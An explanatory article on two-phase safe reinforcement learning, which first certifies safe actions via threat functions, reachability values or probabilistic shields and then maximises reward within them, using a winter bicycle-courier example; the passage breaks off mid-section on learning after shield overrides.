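# Two-phase safe decision-making: measuring safety first, then seeking reward among the policies certified safe

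## Safe decision problems and the two-phase approach

Two-phase safe decision-making is a family of methods for choosing actions over time when some outcomes are unacceptable. The first phase measures how dangerous each action is in each situation, regardless of how useful it is. The second phase looks for the most useful behaviour that uses only the actions judged safe enough. Versions exist in aircraft control software, robotics research and some language model guardrails. Their guarantees differ considerably, mostly because their designers mean different things by "safe".

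### States, actions, rewards and harm

A bicycle courier delivering parcels across a city in winter faces a decision problem. The courier's *state* at any moment consists of their location, their speed, the number of parcels left, and whether the road is icy. The courier picks an *action*, such as braking or cutting across the frozen park. The next state depends partly on chance, since the same turn on ice sometimes ends upright and sometimes in a fall. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, such as a point per parcel delivered minus a little for each minute. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probabilities of several actions. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from that state onward under a given policy.

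States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

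$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the business of finding a high-value policy by trial and error.

Nothing in the problem so far keeps the courier from falling. The obvious remedy is to give a fall a large negative reward, but Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) objected to this approach in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (first published in 2005). Their example is a chemical plant that explodes if the pressure gets too high. The plant's reward is its yield, and it seems wrong to treat an explosion as lost yield when lives are at stake. The penalty also has a practical problem. A policy trained with it will tend to avoid explosions, but the operator still won't know how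 likely one is.

The standard alternative is to keep two sets of books. Each step earns a reward $r$ and, separately, incurs a harm $d \ge 0$. A constrained MDP then asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^{t} d_t\Big] \le c,$$

with $\beta$ a discount factor for harm and $c$ the limit. This is the form that Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019) use in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, the paper that gave the two-phase approach its clearest statement.

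Suppose the park shortcut earns the courier 10 points a run with a 4 per cent chance of a fall, and the main road earns 7 points with a 1 per cent chance. A fall counts as one unit of harm, there is no discounting, and the limit on expected harm is 0.02. Only the main road meets the limit by itself. But a courier who chooses the park with probability one third on each run has an expected harm of exactly 0.02 and earns 8 points on average, the most any policy can earn within the limit. Optimal policies in constrained MDPs often randomise like this. This may not be acceptable in practice, because every run through the park carries twice the permitted risk and only the average meets the limit.

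### Four safety requirements

A limit on expected harm is therefore only one way to say "safe". Four requirements recur in this field.

| Requirement | Formal statement | For the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected accumulated harm | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\sum_t \beta^t d_t] \le c$ | At most 0.02 falls per run on average (with $\beta = 1$) |
| Limit on the probability of any failure | $P_{\pi}(\text{some failure in the run}) \le \delta$ | At most two runs in a hundred include a fall |
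| No failure with probability 1 | $P_{\pi}(\text{some failure in the run}) = 0$ | The chance of a fall is zero |
| No failure under worst-case disturbance | No failure for any sequence of disturbances the model permits | No fall even if every patch of ice is as slippery as the model permits |

Two policies can have the same expected harm but very different probabilities of failure. If one courier falls twenty times in a single run out of a thousand, and another falls once in each of twenty runs out of a thousand, both average 0.02 falls per run, but the first has a failure probability of 0.1 per cent and the second 2 per cent. Expected harm and probability of failure are equal when the first failure ends the run. Geibel and Wysotzki use this setup. Their harm signal is 1 when the process enters an error state, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step, so the undiscounted sum is either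 0 or 1 and its expectation is the probability of failure. With discounting, this equality no longer holds. If $\beta = 0.95$, a crash at step 100 adds less than 0.006 to the total, so a policy that merely postpones its accidents looks much safer than it is.

Some systems need a requirement of zero probability of reaching a bad state. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where going over the limit once can wreck the hardware. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a filter enforcing this requirement must block any action that could later lead to a bad state with any positive probability, and so may block most actions. Under such a filter, a courier who had to cross real ice would stay at home. Limits above zero are therefore of interest, although Heck and colleagues prove that some of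 the strong guarantees available for a zero limit do not carry over to them.

The worst-case requirement doesn't use probabilities, only a list of what can happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second drains out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A controller that guards against the worst case does not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could then fill the tank. It keeps the valve closed even though some water would usually drain and the tank would not fill.

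In a finite model, requiring failure to have probability zero is equivalent to requiring safety in the worst case if the permitted disturbances are exactly the outcomes with positive probability. This is because a failure takes finitely many steps, and a finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability. The two requirements can differ when the list of disturbances is coarser than reality, which is normal because a coarse list is much easier to get right than a table of probabilities.

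### The one-phase alternative: a price on harm

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP does not separate safety from reward at all. It puts a price on harm, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, and trains the policy on the combined score $r - \lambda d$. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how training adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\big(\text{expected harm of the current policy} - c\big),$$

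where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\lambda$ never goes below zero. If the policy causes too much harm the price rises, and if there is slack the price falls.

For the courier, the critical value of the multiplier is 100. Below it the park scores better, above it the main road does, and at exactly 100 both score 6. The update raises the multiplier while the courier rides through the park and lowers it while the courier keeps to the road, so the multiplier hovers around 100 and the policy switches back and forth. The one-in-three mixture that solves the problem is only one of many policies that tie at 100. In theory, the right multiplier, with mixing where needed, recovers the optimum for finite constrained MDPs. But this guarantee applies only to the end point of the updates, and the policy used before then may well break the limit.

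Geibel and Wysotzki used a related scheme. They scored a policy as $\xi V - \rho$, where $V$ is its value, $\rho$ is its probability of reaching an error state and $\xi$ is a weight. The algorithm starts at $\xi = 0$, where only risk counts, and raises the weight until the risk of some state exceeds the user's threshold. On a six-by-six grid with dangerous squares along two edges and a threshold of 0.13, it stopped at $\xi = 0.64$, with a policy between the safest and the most rewarding. Each increase in the weight required another round of learning for both risk and value.

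The main drawback of the one-phase approach is having to estimate harm again for each new policy. Expected harm depends on the whole policy. If the courier acts differently at one corner, the streets that follow will be different, with different ice, so the old estimate no longer applies. Maeda and colleagues attribute the difficulty of constrained MDPs to this repeated estimation. Every update produces a new policy, and judging it means averaging over possible futures whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run and with the number of objects moving at random.

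Sampling avoids the exponential sum but estimates the risk of rare accidents poorly. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy crashes in fewer than one run in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without a crash. Maeda and colleagues report that constrained policy optimisation, a well-known method that repeatedly searches for a better policy close to the current one, needs several dozen updates on a simple benchmark and several thousand on harder ones. Checking a thousand updates to the same standard would take 30 million runs. Practical methods use rougher estimates, so they satisfy the constraint only approximately.

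Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, in *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also object that an agent trained on task and safety together has to pass through a great many unsafe states to learn. This objection seems weaker, because a separate safety phase that learns from experience also needs to include accidents, and Rahman and colleagues themselves train an adversary to cause them. The advantage of separating the phases is that those accidents can happen once, preferably in a simulator.

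### The two-phase procedure

The two-phase approach moves the safety check in front of the search for reward:

1. Choose a measure of harm and a limit on it.
2. In the *safety-evaluation phase*, compute a *safety measure*, which gives for each state and action a number (or a plain yes or no) for how dangerous the action is there.
3. Keep the actions whose danger is below a threshold. These actions, and the policies built from them, are the *certified set*. For states where no action passes, appoint a *fallback policy* to take over.
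4. In the *reward-seeking phase*, maximise expected reward by any ordinary method, choosing only within the certified set.

Maeda and colleagues measure safety with the *threat function*, the expected future harm of taking an action now and following a fixed baseline policy afterwards. Because the baseline is fixed, updating the reward-seeking policy in the second phase does not change the threat function, so safety does not have to be evaluated again. But the agent will not actually follow the baseline afterwards, so the threshold for single actions generally has to be stricter than the limit for the whole run.

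Such a measure is called *reward-independent* because its definition refers to neither the reward function nor the policy that the second phase will produce. Doubling the courier's pay per parcel, for example, does not change the danger of crossing the park at speed. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk meets only the first condition, since it does not refer to reward but is the risk of the policy in training and changes with every update. Even with a reward-independent measure, someone must still decide what counts as harm and how much of it is tolerable, and a change in the ice can make the measure wrong.

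The separation can reduce the reward. With a single choice of route and a threshold of 0.02, the park route fails and the road route passes, so the second phase earns 7 points, compared with 8 for the randomising optimum. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the optimal solution of the constrained MDP, which they accept in order to put safety first.

### Origins

The oldest of these roots is in control engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses the problem of factories that were afraid to update their software. In one anecdote, a research department had found a way to raise a plant's yield, but the line manager refused to install it because the last code change had shut down the whole process. The paper's solution, the Simplex architecture, lets engineers replace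 control software while the plant is running, even if the new software has errors. It divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. It also separates safety specifications, which exclude mishaps, from performance specifications such as response time. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a vapour-deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

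Sha later illustrated the principle, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, with the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and hard to verify, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary one could keep it stable. The safety case therefore needs assurance only that the simple controller can still take over, not a proof that the complex one is correct. Simplex thus already has a fallback policy with a certified region around it, but it has no phase that optimises inside that region. The complex controller is designed beforehand, and a monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside the region.

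In a 2005 paper, Geibel and Wysotzki defined danger separately from reward in reinforcement learning, though they then combined the two to find a policy. In 2008, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, combined a learned safety function with a backup policy. Their test case was a simulated gas turbine, where more fuel increases output but also causes humming in the combustion chamber that can build up until it does damage. Many states in the simulation have acceptable current rewards but lead inevitably to damage. Hans and colleagues call a state "supercritical" if no policy starting from it can guarantee to avoid harm.

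Their safety function estimates the lowest reward still to come if the agent takes an action and then follows the backup policy. This is very close to the threat function in outline, but it depends on the reward function, because Hans and colleagues define a damaging transition as one whose reward falls below a threshold. A new reward function would therefore change which transitions count as safe. Exploration stayed safe in both of their experiments, but the agent explored less with a backup policy learned from only 324 recorded transitions than with a hand-written one. The weaker backup policy made actions look unsafe too early, which shows that the size of a certified set depends on the quality of the backup policy.

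Shielding separated safety from reward more sharply. Before learning starts, Alshiekh and colleagues compute a *shield*, a component that keeps the learner to safe actions. They build it from a coarse model of the environment and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or for some time after an event. In their water tank example, the specification requires the valve to keep each new setting for three seconds. It doesn't cover energy use, which the learner is meant to reduce.

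Maeda and colleagues applied the same separation to constrained MDPs, where some harm is allowed. They called the two halves the *reconnaissance MDP*, which has a danger function in place of a reward function, and the *planning MDP*, which is the original problem with the uncertified actions removed. They say their closest predecessor is a 2018 method for autonomous driving by Bouton and colleagues, which also computes a set of permitted actions for each state. The revised version, *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2021), places more emphasis on the simulator, which can deliberately oversample rare, dangerous events during reconnaissance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) had meanwhile presented a similar two-step method for agents that do not know the safety constraints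 at the outset. The agent first expands the region it can certify as safe, then optimises reward inside it.

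## What the safety-evaluation phase computes

Designers mostly use one of four safety measures in the safety-evaluation phase. All four cover more than the next step, because an action that does no harm now may lead to a state where harm is hard to avoid. They differ in what they count and in how designers assume the agent will behave afterwards.

We can compare them with a small example. Suppose the courier has three icy stretches of road left before the depot. Riding across a stretch ends in a fall 4 per cent of the time, walking the bicycle across never does, and the rest of the route is harmless. How dangerous is it to ride across the first stretch, and how dangerous is it to walk?

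### The threat function

The threat function of Maeda and colleagues assumes that the agent follows a baseline policy $\eta$ after the present action. For a run that ends at time $T$, with discounting counted from the present step, it satisfies

$$\mathcal{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[d_{t+1} + \beta \sum_{a'} \eta(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, \mathcal{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a') \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big], \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\eta}_T = 0.$$

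This is the usual equation for the value of an action, with harm in place of reward. Because the run has a last step, a program can solve the equation by starting there and working backwards, one pass per time step. It can also estimate the value by simulating many runs and averaging the harm.

If the baseline is to ride everywhere and there is no discounting, riding the first stretch has a threat of 0.12 falls and walking it has a threat of 0.08. These figures assume that the courier gets up after a fall and carries on. For accidents that end the run, Maeda and colleagues use a variant:

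$$\mathcal{T}^{\eta}_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[d_{t+1} + (1-d_{t+1}) \sum_{a'} \eta(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, \mathcal{T}^{\eta}_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a') \;\Big|\; s_t = s,\, a_t = a\Big].$$

Here $d_{t+1}$ is 1 if the step causes an accident and 0 otherwise. The factor $1-d_{t+1}$ replaces the discount, so later danger counts only if no accident has happened yet, and the result is the probability of an accident. For riding it is $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0784 \approx 0.115$, a little below 0.12 because only the courier's first fall counts.

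### The smallest achievable probability of failure

A different measure drops the baseline and takes the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their shield on this number. Written as $\rho^*(s)$, it satisfies

$$\rho^*(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho^*(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

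A function that satisfies such an equation is a *fixed point*, since applying the right-hand side to it changes nothing. An equation can have several fixed points. If the courier can stand still at the roadside, the equation sets the risk at that state equal to the smaller of itself and the risk of moving on, and many numbers satisfy this. The correct solution is the smallest, which is zero here because a courier who stands still never falls.

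The risk of an action is the average of $\rho^*$ over the states it may lead to, which is the risk of taking the action now and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The shielding tool that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes this risk for every state and action before training and stores the results. The user chooses how many steps ahead the risk covers. One example uses the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. For the courier, riding the first stretch has a risk of 0.04 and walking it has a risk of 0.

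### The worst-case safety value

*Reachability analysis*, a branch of control theory, works out which states a system can reach, or can avoid, under any disturbance the model permits. It starts from a *margin* $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in states that count as failures. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, define the safety value as the smallest margin along the whole future trajectory, under the best policy and the worst disturbance. Without disturbances, the equation is

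$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. With disturbances, $\max_a V(s')$ becomes $\max_a \min_w V(s')$, where $w$ ranges over the permitted disturbances. If $V(s) \ge 0$, some policy keeps the margin from ever going negative, and if $V(s) < 0$, no policy can guarantee this. The sign of $V$ therefore marks the safe set.

Suppose the courier is riding towards a canal at 3 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second. In one-second steps, stopping takes $2 + 1 = 3$ metres. Five metres from the water, the safety value is 2, because the courier can stop with 2 metres to spare. Two metres from the water, it is $-1$ even though the courier is still on dry land, because no action can keep them out of the water. If the model also allows one attempt at braking to fail on the ice, the worst case is that the first attempt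 fails. Stopping then takes $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ metres, and the safety value at five metres falls from 2 to $-1$.

The sign convention varies. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) make $h$ positive in unsafe states, so their safe set is where the value is zero or below. They also show that a score that records only whether the run ever fails gives the same safe set. The margin also measures how much room is left before failure, but neither the margin nor the score gives the probability of failure.

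For systems with random outcomes, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) replaces the margin with the probability of any future violation, because requiring zero risk would exclude too many states. Its recursion is the accident-probability variant of the threat function, except that it also counts a violation in the current state.

### The barrier value

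Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, keep only the distinction between no chance of damage and some chance. Their *barrier value* is 0 if an action followed by a given policy has zero probability of ever causing damage, and $-\infty$ otherwise. For the safest policy, it satisfies

$$B^*(s,a) = \min_{s':\,P(s' \mid s,a)>0} \Big[\log\big(1-d(s,a,s')\big) + \max_{a'} B^*(s',a')\Big],$$

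where $d$ is 1 for a damaging transition and 0 for any other. The logarithm is therefore either 0 or $-\infty$. An action gets $-\infty$ if it can cause damage at once, or if it can lead to a state where every action already has $-\infty$.

Castellano and colleagues add the barrier value to the ordinary value of an action. Because the barrier value is infinite whenever there is a chance of damage, no finite reward can make up for that chance, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty. But the barrier value is the same for a 4 per cent risk as for a risk of one in a billion.

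This table gives each measure for the first icy stretch. In the worst-case row, the margin is 1 while the courier is upright and $-1$ after a fall.

| Safety measure | Assumed behaviour afterwards | Meaning of the number | Ride | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat function | Baseline policy (here, always ride) | Expected harm | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Threat function, accident variant | Baseline policy (here, always ride) | Probability of an accident | 0.115 | 0.078 |
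| Smallest achievable probability of failure | Safest policy | Probability of ever failing | 0.04 | 0 |
| Worst-case safety value | Safest policy, worst disturbance | Smallest future margin | $-1$ | 1 |
| Optimal barrier value | Safest policy | Whether damage is possible at all | $-\infty$ | 0 |

### Danger under a baseline policy and under the safest policy

With a threshold of 0.05, the smallest achievable probability certifies both riding and walking. The threat function certifies neither, even though walking the first stretch is harmless, because its values include the risk from two later stretches that the baseline would ride. If the baseline walked everywhere, the threat function would give 0.04 for riding and 0 for walking, the same as the smallest achievable probability.

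The danger under a fixed policy is never lower than the danger under the safest one, so a fixed baseline gives a certified set that is the same size or smaller. For worst-case safety, Li and colleagues show that the states one policy can keep safe are a subset of those the best policy can keep safe, which are a subset of the states that are not yet failures. Castellano and colleagues note that the barrier value of a poor policy can be $-\infty$ in many places where the optimal one is 0. The overly cautious exploration that Hans and colleagues saw with a weak backup policy has the same cause.

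If one baseline has no more threat than another for every state and action, every action that passes under the more dangerous baseline therefore also passes under the safer one. Maeda and colleagues found that the full set of permitted policies need not grow in the same way, although they had hoped it would. In states where no action passes, their broadest set still permits any choice that is no more dangerous than the baseline's own, and a safer baseline makes that condition stricter.

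A fixed baseline is much easier to compute, because evaluating one policy requires no search for the best one. In two of their experiments, a race round a circuit and an escape from a room full of moving obstacles, Maeda and colleagues found the safest policy too hard to compute, so they used a random policy that kept its course with probability 0.6 and turned left or right with probability 0.2 each. Since this policy never changed, they could simulate it from 100,000 starting states, 10,000 times each, and train a neural network to predict collisions.

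A random driver hits obstacles that an attentive one would avoid, which makes the estimated threat too high. But the estimate could also be too low, because the simulated futures were only five steps long, while the tasks ran for 100 or 200 steps. A collision that was already unavoidable but six steps away added nothing to the threat.

Ganai and colleagues define the safest policy as the one with the lowest discounted total of violations. In a random environment, a policy with a higher chance of one small violation can count as safer than a policy with a lower chance of many large ones. The safest policy by this definition may therefore not have the lowest achievable probability of failure.

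### Lower and upper bounds

The standard way to compute $\rho^*$ is *value iteration*, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. Haddad and Monmege (2016) prove in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that the value after $n$ rounds is the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps. Stopping after $n$ rounds assumes that every run that has not failed by then never will, so the result can only understate the danger.

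The same applies to other measures that have no time limit. Suppose a program computes the worst-case value by starting from $V = h$ and repeating the update. After $n$ rounds, the value covers only the next $n$ steps. The learning algorithm of Castellano and colleagues starts with every barrier value at 0, so actions look safe until experience shows otherwise. A threat function with a fixed end does not have this problem if the program completes all the backward passes.

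Most programs stop value iteration when a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance. At that point the values are changing slowly, but they may not be close to the answer. Haddad and Monmege give an example based on coin tosses. A process starts in the middle of a line, and the first toss sends it left or right. Each later toss either moves it one step further in that direction or sends it back to the middle, and it reaches an end after ten moves in a row. One end is the target state, which here can stand for failure, and the other is safe. By symmetry, the probability of failure is 0.5.

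With a tolerance of 0.001, the widely used program PRISM stopped after 10 rounds and returned a failure probability of 0.00098. With a stopping rule based on relative change, it took 780 rounds and returned 0.198. PRISM reported convergence both times. Half of all runs from this state actually fail, so an operator with a threshold of 0.01 who relied on the first figure would have wrongly certified it as safe.

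Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, ran a 41-state version of this process, for which PRISM returned about 0.194 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. They also found inaccurate results in standard benchmarks, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, point out that the usual rule stops close enough to the true value on most models. When it doesn't, the output contains no warning.

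Haddad and Monmege's remedy is *interval iteration*, which adds a second calculation from above, starting with 1 for every state not already known to be safe. The lower calculation counts all undecided runs as safe and the upper one counts them all as failures, so the true value always lies between the two. The program stops when the gap is smaller than the tolerance. For the coin-toss process, this took 10,548 rounds and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

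The upper calculation needs some preparation. In a state where the courier can stand still, the upper value starts at 1 and can never fall below the risk of moving on, because standing still always leads back to the same value. Haddad and Monmege therefore search the graph of possible transitions for groups of states where the agent can stay for ever without failing. They merge these groups into a single state with risk 0. After that, the number of rounds is at most

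$$m\left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-p^{m})} \right\rceil,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability, and $m$ is a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of reaching an end state from anywhere. For the coin-toss process, $p = 0.5$ and $m = 10$, so the limit is about 70,700 rounds, nearly seven times what the calculation needed.

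A safety guarantee needs the upper bound on risk. If the upper bound is below the threshold, so is the true risk, but the true risk can exceed the threshold even when the lower bound is below it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require the upper bound to be *inductive*: every safe state must have at least one action for which the average bound over the next states is no higher than the bound for the present state. An agent that always takes such an action keeps its overall risk within the bound for its starting state.

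The inductive condition can also be used to check a guess. Hartmanns and Kaminski run ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, raise the result slightly, and apply the update again. If no value goes up, the raised values are a valid upper bound. Otherwise, they continue iterating with a smaller tolerance and repeat the check. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, instead track the probability that a run is still undecided after $k$ steps and use it to bound the missing part of the answer. These methods are useful because interval iteration can be slow. On one small model with a true value of 0.75, interval iteration took about 300,000 rounds, while ordinary value iteration with a tolerance of one in a million stopped at 0.7248.

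A correct method can still be implemented incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report that the published pseudocode for one of these methods had an omission that showed up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They produced a machine-checked proof of interval iteration that covers even the rounding of individual numbers, and their program is about as fast as unverified ones. Pranger and Könighofer's tool now uses methods with guaranteed bounds by default.

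### How far exact computation reaches

All these calculations store a number for every state. In a finite model, designers can reduce the work by leaving out variables that do not affect safety. For example, the number of parcels left does not affect whether the courier falls. Positions and speeds are harder because they vary continuously. Reachability analysis usually lays a grid over the state space and solves the equation at the grid points.

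The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a grid with 101 points per dimension, which has 10,201 points in two dimensions and more than $10^{12}$ in six. The six-dimensional grid would take several terabytes to store. With 30 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has 729 million points and fits in about 6 gigabytes, but a seventh dimension would raise this to about 175 gigabytes. Six dimensions is therefore roughly the practical limit. A robot arm with three joints already reaches it, since each joint has a position and a velocity.

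Even within this limit, the computed values are approximate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that exact values would need an infinitely fine grid and infinitely short time steps. A careful designer therefore leaves some distance between the computed boundary of the safe set and the states the agent may enter.

Beyond six dimensions, researchers mostly train neural networks to approximate the safety value. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on problems with up to 80 dimensions. But accuracy on average does not guarantee that every state in a learned safe set is safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests a learned safe set for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone,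 a size for which no grid solution is available. Between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of simulated flights ended in a collision, depending on the setting. This was the best result among the methods compared, but in a true safe set the figure would be zero. Among dense obstacles, the learned set also covered only 79 per cent of the reference safe set.

### One threat function per obstacle

Moving obstacles add dimensions quickly. In the room task of Maeda and colleagues, the agent had to get past eight of them. Two coordinates, a speed and a heading for each of nine objects make 36 dimensions. Maeda and colleagues avoided this by computing the threat from one obstacle at a time and adding up the results:

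$$\mathcal{T}^{\eta}(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{T}^{\eta,n}\big(s^{(o)}, s^{(n)}, a\big),$$

where $s^{(o)}$ is the state of the agent and $s^{(n)}$ is the state of obstacle $n$. Each term is the probability of a collision in a world that contains only the agent and that obstacle. The inequality is a *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Since all the moving obstacles behaved alike, one learned function served for all eight. A second function, for a fixed point, covered the walls, which Maeda and colleagues treated as rows of fixed points.

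The union bound holds for any events, independent or not. The assumptions are needed so that each one-obstacle world accurately represents its part of the full world. Given the agent's state, the obstacles must move independently of one another, which rules out a crowd whose members step aside for each other. The baseline policy must also choose its actions from the agent's state alone. If it swerved to avoid one obstacle, its chance of hitting another would depend on both, and the separate calculations would be wrong.

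The sum overstates danger partly because it counts overlapping accidents more than once. If each of eight obstacles has a collision probability of 0.1 and the collisions are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.57, but the sum is 0.8, and with more such obstacles it can exceed 1. The difference is tiny for rare accidents. With a probability of 0.002 each, both figures are about 0.016. The overcounting is worse for walls, because a crash that would hit several neighbouring points counts once for each.

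The baseline probably adds more to the overstatement than the double counting does. Because it cannot react to obstacles, every term includes collisions that the real agent could easily avoid. Using the smallest achievable probability for each obstacle would reduce the overstatement, but the sum would no longer be an upper bound, which requires all the terms to assume the same policy. Suppose two carts approach the courier side by side in a narrow lane. The courier could avoid the left-hand cart by moving right, or the right-hand cart by moving left, so each cart alone has a risk of 0. The sum is therefore 0, even though the courier cannot avoid both carts.

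## How the reward-seeking phase is kept inside the certified set

After the first phase certifies a set of actions, the second phase has to keep the agent from taking any others. Designers can remove uncertified actions from the agent's options. They can also let the agent propose any action and replace uncertified proposals with either the fallback policy's action or the nearest certified action. The choice affects what the agent learns from being stopped, and therefore how much reward it ends up with.

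### Removing uncertified actions from the menu

Maeda and colleagues remove actions from the menu. They call an action *secure* in a state if its threat is within the threshold at every time step of the run, and they call a state secure if it has at least one secure action. Their planning MDP differs from the original problem only in the choices:

1. In a secure state, the agent may take any secure action.
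2. In any other state, the agent has no choice and takes the action with the smallest threat.

Suppose the courier has three icy stretches ahead, the baseline policy always rides, and the threshold is 0.05. As before, neither riding nor walking meets the threshold at the first stretch, so the planning MDP forces the courier to walk, which has the smaller threat. At the second stretch, riding has a threat of 0.08 and walking 0.04, so only walking is secure. At the third, riding has a threat of 0.04 and walking 0, so the courier may do either. The only decision left for the reward-seeking phase is therefore whether to ride or walk the last stretch.

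The courier is forced to walk the first stretch because it is the least dangerous option on the baseline's figures, but walking still exceeds the threshold, so it isn't certified safe. This causes no problem here, because the courier's expected harm over the whole route is at most 0.04. But the guarantee of Maeda and colleagues wouldn't cover this courier, since it requires a baseline whose own threat at the start is within the threshold, and the baseline here, always riding, has a threat of 0.12.

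The planning MDP has no constraint left in it, so any ordinary method can solve it, with or without a simulator. Methods that learn action values need one adjustment. They estimate the value of an action from the reward it brings and the best value available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

where $A(s')$ is the menu in state $s'$. If the maximum ran over all actions, the courier would value the second stretch as though they could ride it.

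This technique, usually called masking, suits short lists of actions because it requires a safety value for every action before the agent chooses. Calculating these values takes a lot of computation if each one comes from a simulation. Continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle or a motor torque, can't be listed individually.

### Replacing an action with the fallback policy's

With an override, the safety measure only has to judge the action that the agent proposes. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, train a task policy to seek reward and a fallback policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. Each step then goes as follows:

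1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The shield works out the probability of failure if the agent takes this action and follows the fallback policy from then on.
3. If the probability is below the limit for this step, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the fallback policy's action. At the next step, the task policy proposes again.

The probability in step 2 is the accident variant of the threat function, with the fallback policy as its baseline. The safety guarantee holds for any task policy if the shield computes this probability correctly, the fallback policy is safe enough from the start, and the per-step limits add up to no more than the total risk allowed.

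The rule can also depend on past events. In one test, based on the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, but a single screen doesn't show how long ago the pickup happened. For rules like this, Goodall and Belardinelli add a small automaton to the state, which here counts the steps since the pickup, so the state again contains everything needed to judge the danger.

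### What the learner records after a rejection

When the shield overrides the task policy, the reward comes from an action the policy did not choose, which creates a problem for learning. Suppose the courier can cross the frozen park for 10 points, take the main road for 7, or walk home for 2, and the fallback policy would walk home. Early in training, when the safety measure was still poor, the shield let the courier cross the park and the learner recorded a value of 10. The measure has since improved, and the shield now blocks the crossing.

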